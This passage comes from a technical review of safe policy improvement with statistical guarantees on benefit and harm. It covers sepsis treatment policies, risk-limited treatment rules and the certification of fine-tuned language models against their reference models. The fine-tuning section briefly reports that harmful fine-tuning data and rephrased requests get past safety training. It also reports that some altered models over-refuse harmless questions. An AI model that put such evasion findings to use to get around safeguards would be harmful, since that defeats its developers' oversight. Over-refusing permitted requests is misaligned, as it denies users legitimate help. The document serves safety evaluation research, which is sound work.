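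The bias towards early endings also helps to explain the survival score of 97.68. A reward of 100 shrinks by 1 percent per window, so a score that high would require an average stay of at most about 14 hours, even if every patient survived. Actual survivors stayed 57 hours on average. Part of the apparent gain therefore seems to come from predicted early discharges that no drug could bring about. But a doubly robust estimate is only partly based on the model, so the score can't be read this literally.

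Users can check for this problem without a new policy. Ji and colleagues simulated the doctors' own behavior in the estimated model and compared the lengths of the simulated and real stays. The simulated stays were too short, so the fault had to be in the model. The shape of the distribution differed more clearly than the average length, so comparing only averages might have missed the problem.

### A cost made from the data

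The sepsis cost measures how often a policy chooses treatments that doctors rarely give, which is only indirectly related to harm. A treatment that causes bleeding adds no cost if doctors give it often, while a better treatment that they seldom give adds 10 points each time. The cost also depends on the size of the database. With ten times as many patients, a treatment that now has 5 records would have about 50 and would no longer count as rare, although its effect on patients would be the same.

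A cost that measures harm directly would be more informative. Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, give the example of the sepsis drug Xigris. A trial of 1,690 patients found that it lowered the 28-day death rate by 6 percentage points, from 31 percent in the control group, and the FDA approved it in 2001. A separate analysis linked the drug to a 1.5-point rise in serious bleeding. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2011 as evidence of adverse effects grew. Under the joint guarantee, Xigris would meet the reward condition but violate a constraint on bleeding with a slack below 1.5 points. The rare-treatment cost would not have reflected the bleeding once doctors were using the drug widely.

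More recent sepsis work mostly defines safety by measurements on the patient. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) limits blood lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen, to 8.5 millimoles per liter. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the lactate limit at 4.0, and also limits vasopressor dose and requires a blood oxygen saturation of at least 88 percent. A lactate of 6 violates only the second paper's lactate limit, so choosing an absolute threshold is again difficult. A constraint could instead require that a new policy's patients spend no more time above 4.0 than the clinicians' patients do.

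Other researchers measure safety by how closely a policy matches the doctors' decisions. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how far a policy's doses deviate from the clinicians' and how often the two agree on extreme treatments. A policy that copied the doctors' mistakes would score perfectly on both measures. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) combines four measures: whether patients stay in conditions that the data cover, agreement with clinicians, estimated outcomes, and whether vital signs stay within safe ranges. Together these are more informative, but a method could do well on all four in old records and confounding could still distort its results.

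### Scores that share the same assumptions

Satija and colleagues evaluated their policies with the same states, recorded variables and kind of data that they used to learn them. If the grouping of patients into states hides a difference between them, or the database omits a reason for treatment, learning and evaluation are biased in the same direction. The test patients were different, but the same doctors treated them for the same unrecorded reasons.

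The scores also require the doctors' treatment probabilities, which researchers estimate from how often each treatment occurs in a state. Satija and colleagues' theory assumes one known baseline policy, while an intensive care database combines the decisions of many doctors. If one doctor gives more vasopressors because he treats the hardest cases, the estimated probabilities average his choices with his colleagues', so the importance weights are wrong for all of them.

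H-OPT's test doesn't require a model of how patients change. In the sepsis study, however, Satija and colleagues found only the two doubly robust estimators reliable enough, and both use such a model.

They warn that their scores are proxies and that none of the policies is ready for intensive care. A prospective trial would avoid most of these problems. Doctors would follow the policy's advice for a randomly chosen group of patients and give the rest usual care, so unrecorded severity would be about the same in both groups. The trial could start with a small share of the candidate policy mixed into the baseline, since H-OPT already mixes the two.

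### One decision under a risk limit

For many one-time medical decisions, data come from a randomized trial, which greatly reduces confounding because the trial sets the treatment probabilities. Wang, Fu and Zeng (2017), in *Learning Optimal Personalized Treatment Rules in Consideration of Benefit and Risk*, studied insulin treatment for type 2 diabetes. They sought the rule with the highest expected benefit (better blood sugar control) among rules whose expected risk (hypoglycemia, or low blood sugar) stays below a fixed limit.

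To see what the best rule looks like, suppose there are three equally large groups of patients. Under standard treatment, 5 percent of each group have an episode of hypoglycemia. The table shows what intensive treatment adds:

| Group | Benefit | Added risk | Benefit per point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 12 points | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 3 points | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 6 points | 0.05 |

Treating everyone intensively gives the highest average benefit, 0.8, but raises the risk to 12 percent. If the limit is 7 percent, the three groups' added risks can sum to at most 6 points. The best rule starts with the group that gains the most benefit per point of added risk. It treats all of group B, which adds 3 points, and a quarter of group A, which adds the other 3. The average benefit is (0.9 + 0.25 × 1.2)/3 = 0.4. A rule that started with group A, where the benefit is largest, could treat only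 half of it, for an average benefit of 0.2.

The rule stops at a ratio of 0.1 per point, which is the multiplier found by solving the Lagrangian game. Treating a quarter of a group means picking patients at random, which is necessary only because the example has three groups. If the ratio varies smoothly from patient to patient, a cut-off is enough.

Doubleday et al. (2021) describe Wang and colleagues' two methods. One estimates each patient's benefit and risk by regression and derives a treatment rule from these estimates, while the other learns the rule directly by solving a classification problem. In the diabetes trial, the rules relied mainly on three of 18 measurements (long-term blood sugar, body mass index and fasting glucose) and kept hypoglycemia under control in both the training and the test data.

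Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that the method came without theoretical justification. In *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, they supply one and extend the method to several treatment stages, each with its own risk limit. They work backwards from the last stage, finding the best rule for each stage assuming that patients get the best treatment afterwards.

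The backward method works only if the risk at each stage depends on the current treatment and not on earlier ones, which is called the acute risk assumption. This is plausible for hypoglycemia, which follows an insulin dose quickly. It would fail for kidney damage that builds up over years, because the risk at stage two would then depend on the stage-one rule, which the method hasn't chosen yet.

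The error in the achieved risk shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many patients. The error in the benefit shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many. Studies of this kind often have only a few hundred patients, so the true risk can noticeably exceed the limit. Neither method includes a final test. To get a joint guarantee, a user would have to hold back part of the trial data and use it to test both benefit and risk against the existing treatment.

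### Certified cut-offs

Doctors often treat everyone whose score is above a cut-off, for instance a predicted risk. Cho, Kallus and colleagues certify a change in the cut-off, in three steps:

1. On 20 percent of the records, choose one or several promising cut-offs.
2. On the other 80 percent, estimate how much each would improve the average outcome over the current cut-off.
3. Adopt one only if its lower confidence bound is above zero.

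As with abstention, only patients whose treatment changes add noise, and here those are the patients between the old and new cut-offs. The single-candidate version picks the cut-off with the highest product of estimated gain and predicted chance of passing. The other version starts with the cut-off most likely to pass and adds more ambitious ones as long as all of them are still expected to pass together.

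Testing several cut-offs requires a wider margin than testing one, but the margin can be narrower than if the failure probability were divided equally among them. Suppose one cut-off changes the treatment of 10 percent of patients and another changes the treatment of 20 percent, including those same patients. If outcomes are equally noisy across patients, the estimates for the two cut-offs have a correlation of √(0.10/0.20) ≈ 0.71, so they tend to err together. The method simulates these correlated errors to find the narrowest margin that covers all the cut-offs.

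At δ = 0.05, both versions found improvements more than twice as often as HCPI with a t-test in two artificial settings, and about 50 percent more often in resampled data on French job seekers. HCPI with a bound that holds for any sample size found no improvements, although at least half of the cut-offs were better than the baseline. The new method's guarantee is exact only in the limit of infinitely many records, and it covers only one outcome. To handle a separate cost as well, the method would have to simulate the errors in reward and cost jointly across all cut-offs.

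### Average harm and the share of patients made worse

All these guarantees concern averages. If a new treatment saves ten patients and kills five who would otherwise have lived, it improves the average outcome and passes a test on deaths. Wu and colleagues argue that a treatment rule should also limit the harm rate, the proportion of people who would do well without the treatment and badly with it.

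In their example, a drug helps 80 percent of one group and harms the other 20 percent. In a second group, it helps 60 percent and makes no difference to the rest. The average effect is 0.6 in both. Suppose that half of the unaffected patients in the second group recover with or without the drug and half never do. Then 80 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recover in each group. A randomized trial of any size could not tell the groups apart, because researchers see each patient's outcome either with the drug or without it, but not both.

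The data can only give a range. Let μ₁ be the recovery rate with treatment and μ₀ the rate without it. The harm rate is at most the smaller of μ₀ and 1 − μ₁, which is 20 percent here, and it could be zero. Wu and colleagues narrow the range by assuming something about how the two outcomes are related:

- If the outcomes with and without treatment are independent among similar patients, the harm rate is μ₀(1 − μ₁) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent.
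- If they are positively correlated, 4 percent is the upper limit. A positive correlation is often reasonable, since a healthier patient tends to do better either way.

With a 5 percent limit on the harm rate, the worst-case rule can treat at most a quarter of these patients, while the rule that assumes a positive correlation can treat all of them. Choosing between the rules depends entirely on that assumption, which no trial can check.

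Wu and colleagues also propose a compromise between the two, which caps the upper limits at a value that only a share α of patients exceed. They describe this as keeping the harm rate below the limit with probability 1 − α. But that probability is over patients, not repeated datasets, so it isn't a failure probability like δ. If the worst case held for the patients above the cap, the true harm rate could exceed the limit by almost α.

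How much the harm rate should count is debatable. Before treatment, a patient in either group has the same chance of recovery, so someone who cares only about that chance has no reason to prefer one group's drug to the other's. The medical principle of doing no harm supports a separate limit on the harm rate, because it treats causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one. With such a limit, the best rule gives the treatment only where the share it helps exceeds 1 + β times the share it harms, and β rises as the limit gets stricter.

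Hypoglycemia, the risk in the diabetes study, is different because the trial recorded it as a separate event in both arms. Its average rate is therefore known up to sampling error, so the joint guarantee can cover it. The guarantee can't cover the share of patients made worse unless the user replaces that unknown rate with an upper limit like those above and accepts the assumption behind it. The comparison would also have to change, because Wu and colleagues compare each patient with no treatment, while a hospital replacing a baseline policy would need to know what that patient would have received under the old one.

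## Fine-tuning a language model without making it more harmful than its reference model

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of a particular task or style. The original model, called the reference model, serves as the baseline policy, and the fine-tuned model is the candidate. The developer wants the candidate to be more useful without giving harmful answers more often. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't ensure this, even when none of the new examples is harmful.

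Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on four harmless tasks. They then gave each model 1,840 unsafe requests. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, marked as harmful:

| Fine-tuning task | Llama, 1B | Llama, 8B | Qwen, 4B | Qwen, 8B |
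|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Grade-school math | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Harmfulness rose in 11 of the 16 cases. Some of the changes are tiny, such as the rise from 6.8 to 7.0 percent, which is about four answers. The two largest changes are probably exaggerated. ARC answers are single letters, and models fine-tuned on ARC often replied to unsafe requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as harmful.

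*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from, and found that medical fine-tuning lowered safety in three model families and raised it in a fourth. According to *DataShield* (2026), a model fine-tuned on harmless data can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but it complies more readily. Harmful training data do far more damage. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) cites experiments in which ten harmful examples were enough for over 90 percent of attacks to succeed.

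### Two models, one set of prompts

A developer can give the same prompt to the fine-tuned and reference models and compare their answers, so the comparison needs no importance weights, which could become enormous for an answer hundreds of words long. A hospital, by contrast, sees each patient's outcome under only one treatment.

The developer can also run the candidate as often as necessary without exposing any user to it. What remains scarce is reliable verdicts on the answers. For prompt x, let y be the candidate's answer and y′ the reference model's answer, and let c be a cost that a person or a program assigns to an answer. Each prompt then contributes one paired difference:

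d = c(x, y) − c(x, y′)

The average of d estimates how much more harmful the candidate is on prompts like these.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model r, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is

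σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A 2-point lead means people prefer the higher-scoring answer 88 percent of the time. The language model then learns to write high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps its answer probabilities close to the reference model's.

A single score, like any weighted sum, can hide an increase in harm behind a gain in helpfulness. Dai, Pan and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with Safe RLHF, which collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm. It trains a reward model on the first set and a cost model C on the second, then maximizes the average reward while requiring an average cost of at most 0. A multiplier on the cost enforces the limit, as in the Lagrangian game. But Safe RLHF gives no bound on the probability that the finished model breaks the limit.

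### HC-RLHF: a pessimistic constraint and a final test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add the missing test. Their method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian pattern:

1. Split the prompts into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, maximize the reward while keeping a pessimistic estimate of the average cost below a limit τ.
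3. Generate the candidate's answers to the m test prompts, and score each one with the cost model.
4. Return the candidate if the average cost plus t·s/√m is at most τ, where s is the standard deviation of the costs. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The printed algorithm omits τ from its last step, which matters only when τ isn't zero. The guarantee is approximate, as with any t-test on held-out data. Hoeffding's inequality would give an exact guarantee for bounded costs, but with a wider margin. If costs ranged over 40 units with a standard deviation of 5, the margin at δ = 0.1 with 4,000 prompts would be 0.68, compared with 0.10 for the t-test.

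The pessimistic estimate in step 2 is the average cost plus K standard deviations, where

K = 4·t/√B + 2·t/√m

and B is the number of answers in one training batch. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With B = 128, m = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.50. The final test needs a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so training aims for a margin about 25 times larger. In the example with a standard deviation of 5, it pushes the average cost about 2.5 units below τ, although 0.1 would be enough for an even chance of passing. A candidate that gets there will almost always pass, but it may give up helpfulness to do so.

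τ can be hard to interpret because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Costs of 3 and 1 predict the same human choices as costs of −7 and −9, so the comparisons can't determine where zero should be. Safe RLHF adds terms to the cost model's training that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF drops these terms, so a cost of 0 may not separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Comparing costs with the reference model's avoids this problem because any constant that the cost model adds for a prompt cancels when one cost is subtracted from the other.

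### What the HC-RLHF experiments found

Chittepu and colleagues tested three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. For two of them, a larger model, GPT-4o mini, compared answers from HC-RLHF with answers from Safe RLHF. The table shows how often HC-RLHF won, tied and lost:

| Judged on | Prompts | Llama, 3B | Qwen, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 100 | 55 / 15 / 30 | 57 / 14 / 29 |
| Harmlessness | 100 | 46 / 25 / 29 | 49 / 18 / 33 |
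| Overall, on safety-related prompts | 83 | 23 / 46 / 14 | 29 / 37 / 17 |

The lead on helpfulness is probably real. If the two methods were equally helpful, gaps this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The evidence for a lead on harmlessness is weaker, since equally harmless methods would produce such gaps about 6 to 10 percent of the time.

The comparison with the reference model is more relevant to a joint guarantee. In that comparison, the Llama version of HC-RLHF won 87 times and lost 11 on helpfulness, and won 85 times and lost 7 on harmlessness. These measurements are not part of the certificate, which covers only cost, so a model that became safe by becoming unhelpful could still pass the test.

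Another experiment tested five limits on the Llama model, with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. Both methods met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met those of −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run, so the results can't show a failure rate, but they fit what the large training margin would produce.

To estimate the failure rate, the researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with τ = 0, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training prompts resampled from a larger set. None of the 30 returned models broke the limit. If n trials produce no failures, the exact upper bound on the true failure rate is 1 − a^(1/n), where a is the allowed error. With a = 0.05 and n = 30, this is 9.5 percent, just below the guaranteed maximum of 10 percent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version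 of the formula, which gives 11.6 percent. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent with the one-sided formula would take 299 runs without a failure.

A larger problem is that all 30 candidates passed the test. The test never rejected a bad model, so the same training without any test would have had the same results. Candidates whose true cost is exactly at the limit would be more informative. A correct test with δ = 0.1 should pass about 3 of 30 such candidates.

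The limit is also absolute, so a candidate can pass even if it is more harmful than the model it replaces. For example, if the reference model has an average cost of −6 and the candidate has −2, the candidate passes at τ = 0.

### Testing against the reference model

The paired test fixes this. Suppose a developer gives 4,000 prompts to both models and a judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The reference model gives a harmful answer to 80 prompts and the candidate to 72, with 40 prompts in common. So the candidate alone is harmful on 32 prompts, and the reference model alone on 40. The paired difference is +1 on the 32, −1 on the 40 and 0 everywhere else:

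- mean: (32 − 40)/4,000 = −0.002, or −0.2 points
- variance: 72/4,000 − 0.002² = 0.0180
- standard error: √(0.0180/4,000) = 0.0021
- upper 95 percent bound: −0.002 + 1.645 × 0.0021 = +0.0015, or +0.15 points

The candidate passes with a slack of 0.2 points but fails with zero slack. If the true difference is −0.2 points, a test with zero slack needs about 12,200 prompts for an even chance of passing and about 27,800 for an 80 percent chance. If the two models answered different prompts, an even chance would require about 25,200 prompts per model.

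The developer can read every answer that became harmful on the 32 prompts, whereas no trial in the medical example could show how many patients a new treatment would make worse. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because models usually choose their words at random. Even the reference model might give a harmless answer to a prompt on one run and a harmful one on the next. Generating several answers per prompt would separate this randomness from the effect of fine-tuning.

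A slack of 0.2 percentage points allows a tenth more harm than the reference model's 2 percent. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) uses a much wider margin in a similar test. It compared outputs with and without speculative decoding, which saves time by having a small model draft text and a larger one check it. The paper counted the outputs as equivalent if the difference was within 3 points, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed. Here, that margin would allow the harm rate to rise from 2 percent to 5 percent.

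The paper also applied McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the two verdicts differ to check whether the split could be due to chance. The difference was not significant, but as with Spotify's deterioration tests, that can result from too little data. In the 4,000-prompt example, McNemar's test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.20 for the candidate being safer, which is not enough evidence to claim that it is safer or that it is equally safe.

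In one part of that study, only 10 of 2,859 pairs of outputs differed in whether they were safe. If those ten were evenly split, the upper bound would be +0.18 points, so the data could have supported a slack far smaller than 3 points.

### The matching test for helpfulness

A model that refuses every request is harmless, so the developer must also show that the candidate is still helpful. This test uses ordinary prompts and a lower bound on the candidate's success rate minus the reference model's. Suppose a judge finds the reference model's answer satisfactory on 2,800 of 4,000 ordinary prompts and the candidate's on 2,880, and both succeed on 2,600. The candidate alone then succeeds on 280 prompts and the reference model alone on 200. The difference is +2.0 points with a standard error of 0.55 points, and the lower 95 percent bound is +1.1 points, so the candidate passes even with no slack.

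If a single candidate is fixed in advance, each test can use the full 5 percent level, because the candidate must pass both. The developer can also limit drift over a series of updates by running the first model on today's prompts and comparing every release with it.

The ordinary prompts should include harmless requests that look harmful, because a model that has become too cautious will fail on those first. XSTest, one of the benchmarks that Vishnubhotla and colleagues drew on, has 250 such prompts. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) show why such prompts are needed in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They set about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of a model's parameters to zero, which greatly reduced harmful answers to requests designed to get around its safety training. The altered models mostly kept their general abilities but refused more harmless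 questions about money.

A test on reward should also cover the new task. In a 2026 comparison, one fine-tuning defense kept a Qwen model's harmfulness at the reference level, 34.8 percent against 35.0, but the model solved 13.8 percent of the math problems it was supposed to learn, while the reference model solved 17.0 percent. The fine-tuned model would do well on a harm test that allows some slack but fail a joint test of harm and reward.

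### Training methods that hold a model near its reference

That comparison comes from *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026), whose own method limits harm relative to the reference model during training. The comparison uses a set of prompts paired with safe answers. For each pair, Δ is the log-probability of the safe answer under the reference model minus its log-probability under the candidate. A Δ of 0.1 means the safe answer is about 10 percent less likely under the candidate than under the reference model.

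A limit on the average of Δ can hide severe losses. If Δ is 2 on 5 percent of prompts and 0 on the rest, the average is only 0.1, but on those prompts the safe answer has become about seven times less likely. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore want Δ to exceed 0.1 on at most 5 percent of prompts. Counting prompts gives no smooth quantity for training to follow, so they replace the count with a larger, smoother quantity:

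average of max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) ≤ 0.05

With these numbers, the expression inside the maximum simplifies to 10Δ. The average of Δ, with every negative value set to zero, must then be at most 0.005. The method therefore limits an average in these experiments, but gains on some prompts can't offset losses on others. At each training step, the method follows the ordinary update unless that would push the model toward the limit, in which case it makes the smallest correction that prevents this.

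The experiments were a harsh test, since half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning on a task of sorting text by sentiment, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 54.6 percent of 700 held-out harmful prompts. The figure was 34.0 percent with the new method and 35.0 percent for the reference model. On the math task, the new method averaged 36.0 percent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. A developer who trains only once could easily get a model that is several points worse than the reference.

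The results for a Llama model also show how much the choice of reference matters. The researchers first trained each model on safe answers and used the result as the reference. For Llama, this step raised the harmful share from 55.3 to 78.6 percent. The method then held the share at 77.6 percent after the sentiment task, which meets a limit set relative to the reference but is much worse than the original model. A developer should compare the candidate with the model that users have now, not with an intermediate version.

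Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, instead limit how far the model's weights move. Their method, ESPG, tries 30 randomly altered copies of the model at each step, scores their answers for safety and helpfulness, and moves the weights θ toward the changes that scored well:

new θ = θ + α·g − α·λ·(θ − θ₀)

Here g is the direction of improvement, α the step size, θ₀ the starting weights and λ the strength of the pull back toward them. The method needs only 30 training prompts. In one small reasoning model, it reduced unsafe answers and mostly preserved accuracy in math. But staying close to the starting weights doesn't guarantee similar behavior. Orgad and colleagues' experiment shows that a small change to certain parameters can have a large effect on harmful answers.

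| Method | What it limits | Harm limit relative to the reference? | Stated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (2023) | Average learned cost | No | None |
| HC-RLHF (2025) | Average learned cost, with a margin | No | δ, from a held-out test |
| Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) | Loss of probability on safe answers | Yes | None |
| ESPG (2026) | Distance from the starting weights | Indirectly | None |

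HC-RLHF is the only one of the four with a statistical guarantee, but its cost limit is absolute rather than relative to the reference model. Entesari and Fazlyab's 5 percent is a share of prompts, not a failure probability. A developer can still get the joint guarantee, because the paired test works on a candidate from any training method. To make HC-RLHF relative to the reference, a developer could set τ to the reference model's average cost on the training prompts and replace the final test with the paired one.

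### Errors in the judge

The certificate covers harm as the judge measures it, which may differ from actual harm. HC-RLHF uses the same cost model to set the training constraint and score the final test. Training favors answers that this model rates as harmless, including those it rates wrongly. Testing on fresh prompts doesn't expose those errors, because the same model scores the answers. Latif and colleagues also used one judge for both training and evaluation. Testing with a different judge, or with people, is safer.

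Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to correct for an imperfect judge when the limit is absolute. They describe the judge by two numbers: the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If the true harm rate must stay below L, the flagged rate must stay below

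L′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·L

The user estimates both rates from a small set of human-labeled answers, then lowers the limit further to allow for error in those estimates. Suppose L is 25 percent, the judge has labeled 10,000 answers, and people have labeled 100, of which 25 are harmful. On those 100, the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. Then L′ is 30 percent, but allowing for error at δ = 0.05 lowers the limit on flagged answers to 25.0 percent, which corresponds to a true harm rate of 18.8 percent.

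If the user knew the judge's two rates exactly, a model with a harm rate of up to 24.1 percent could pass. With the 100 human labels and no judge, the limit would be 17.9 percent. Adding 10,000 automatic labels raises that limit by less than one percentage point here, because the uncertainty about the judge is almost as large as the uncertainty the labels remove.

The problem is worse for rare harms. With a limit of 2 percent, the FPR must be known very precisely, and estimating an FPR of 2 percent with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,600 human-labeled harmless answers.

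Comparing the model with its reference is simpler if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. FPR then adds the same constant to both flagged rates, so the difference between them is the true difference times TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.02, a true difference of −0.2 points appears as −0.156, and a slack of 0.2 points must also be reduced to 0.156 when applied to flagged rates.

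The judge's errors still add noise. In the 4,000-prompt example, if the judge errs independently on each answer, the two models' verdicts would differ on about 222 prompts instead of 72. Most of the extra disagreements are false alarms on harmless answers. The upper bound on the flagged difference rises to about +0.46 points, and a test with no slack needs about 61,700 prompts instead of 12,200. Checking the 222 disagreements by hand would remove the false alarms, but people would also need to check a random sample of the other prompts for harm that the judge missed.

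Equal error rates are a strong assumption, because fine-tuning changes the style of the answers. Suppose the judge catches 80 percent of the reference model's harmful answers but only 70 percent of the candidate's. If the true harm rate rises from 2.0 to 2.3 percent, the judge flags 3.56 percent of answers from both models, and the test detects no change. The one-letter replies from the ARC models show the opposite error, where the judge makes the candidate look more harmful than it is. Human labels for a sample of answers from each model would reveal either problem.

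The developer must also decide which part of the output to judge. A model that reasons in writing before answering can give harmful help in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. Latif and colleagues therefore score the reasoning and the answer separately as well as together. They also report how often a model gives no final answer, since a missing answer isn't a refusal.

### Prompts, settings and categories

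Like any held-out test, the paired test assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues state this limit for HC-RLHF and note that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

A change in the mix of prompts can reverse which model has the lower harm rate. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the harm rate on ordinary prompts from 1.5 to 1.0 percent but raises it on deliberate attacks from 10 to 15 percent. If 5 percent of the test prompts are attacks, the candidate appears safer, with an overall rate of 1.70 percent against 1.93 for the reference. If attacks make up 20 percent of prompts after release, the candidate's rate is 3.8 percent and the reference's is 3.2. The candidate is more harmful overall once attacks exceed about 9 percent of prompts. A developer who can't predict that share should test ordinary prompts and attacks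 separately and require the candidate to pass both tests.

Different benchmarks can lead to different conclusions for the same reason. One model that Latif and colleagues tested had received reinforcement learning on math without the usual safety training. Its rate of unsafe answers was lower than its starting model's on one benchmark (35.1 versus 39.0 percent) but higher on another (39.2 versus 35.4 percent).

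The certificate also holds only for the settings used in the test. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning at length first, using the same weights. Latif and colleagues found that turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes they tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest increase was not statistically significant. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two values of temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. A developer who lets users change these settings has to test each combination or limit which ones users can choose.

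Even on the right prompts, average harm can fall while one category gets worse. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 prompts concern self-harm. The reference model gives a harmful answer to 4 of them and the candidate to 14. On the other 3,800 prompts, harmful answers fall from 76 to 58. The totals are still 80 and 72, so the overall test gives the same result as before, although harmful answers to the self-harm prompts have more than tripled.

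A separate test for each category would catch this without dividing δ, but each test needs enough prompts from its category. If a category has 200 prompts and the models disagree on it as much as they do on the full set, the margin is about 1.6 points, which is too wide to certify a slack of 0.2 points. Certifying that slack takes thousands of prompts in each category.

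## How to check a claimed guarantee on reward and cost

Suppose a developer hands a hospital a new policy with a certificate that reads "safe with 95 percent confidence". Those words fit many different claims, so the hospital should start by asking what the developer has actually shown:

- Which objectives did the developer test? A certificate on harm alone doesn't rule out a policy that is harmless because it is useless.
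- What did the developer compare the policy with? It could be the baseline's true performance, the baseline's average in the log or a fixed number.
- How much slack did the developer allow on each objective, in that objective's own units?
- Does δ cover all the objectives together? The developer has to divide it among separate bounds, but not among tests that a single candidate, fixed in advance, must all pass.
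- Does the guarantee hold for this amount of data, or only in the limit of infinitely many records, like the one that Cho, Kallus and colleagues prove for treatment cut-offs?

The next step is to put the numbers into the bound. S-OPT, the method that limits changes where data are scarce, allows a loss of ε · v_max/(1 − γ) on each objective. The sepsis result with all the weight on survival used ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, so the permitted loss is v_max, whatever δ is. Survival scores run from −100 to 100, so v_max is 100. The bound therefore allows the score to fall from the clinicians' 64.78 to about −35, which would mean that roughly 30 percent of patients survive instead of 86 percent. The cost starts at zero and can't exceed its own v_max, so the bound permits any possible rise in cost.

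A bound is empty if the loss it permits is at least as large as the distance from the baseline to the worst possible score. In the language model example, the paired test on 4,000 prompts gave a bound that is far from empty. It limited the rise in harmful answers to 0.15 percentage points above the reference model's rate of 2 percent.

### How many deployed policies are unsafe

Even a correct guarantee with δ = 0.05 doesn't mean that 95 percent of deployed policies are safe. Suppose developers submit 1,000 candidates, each with its own test data, and 900 of them are unsafe. Unsafe candidates pass the test 5 percent of the time and safe ones 30 percent of the time:

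- 900 × 0.05 = 45 unsafe candidates pass
- 100 × 0.30 = 30 safe candidates pass

Of the 75 deployed policies, 45 (60 percent) are unsafe. The guarantee still holds, because only 45 of the 1,000 uses of the procedure (4.5 percent) ended with an unsafe deployment.

A hospital that already holds a certified policy needs a different figure, the share of unsafe policies among those that passed. If u is the share of candidates that are unsafe, a the rate at which unsafe ones pass and b the rate at which safe ones pass, that share is

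u·a / (u·a + (1 − u)·b)

The test controls only a.

This share is easy to confuse with δ. Chittepu and colleagues' theorem correctly limits the chance that their method returns an unsafe language model, counting "no solution found" as safe. But they end the proof by claiming that the candidate itself is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. That doesn't follow, because a poor training method could produce an unsafe candidate every time. Cho, Kallus and colleagues similarly say that a cut-off that has passed their test has probability 1 − γ of improving on the baseline, where γ is their symbol for δ.

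In one of their own simulations, the treatment lowers everyone's outcome by 0.25 on average and the baseline treats nobody, so every other policy is worse. Choosing the cut-off with the highest estimated gain produced a policy worse than the baseline more than 80 percent of the time. The methods with a safety test all kept their error rates below the chosen limit, but every new policy they adopted was worse than the baseline.

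Several changes would lower the 60 percent. The table uses a normal approximation for the pass rates and assumes that the unsafe candidates are exactly at the limit:

| Change | Unsafe candidates that pass | Safe candidates that pass | Unsafe share of deployed policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 60% |
| δ = 0.01 | 9 of 900 | 11 of 100 | 44% |
| Four times as much test data | 45 of 900 | 72 of 100 | 38% |
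| Both | 9 of 900 | 47 of 100 | 16% |
| Only half of the candidates unsafe | 25 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 14% |

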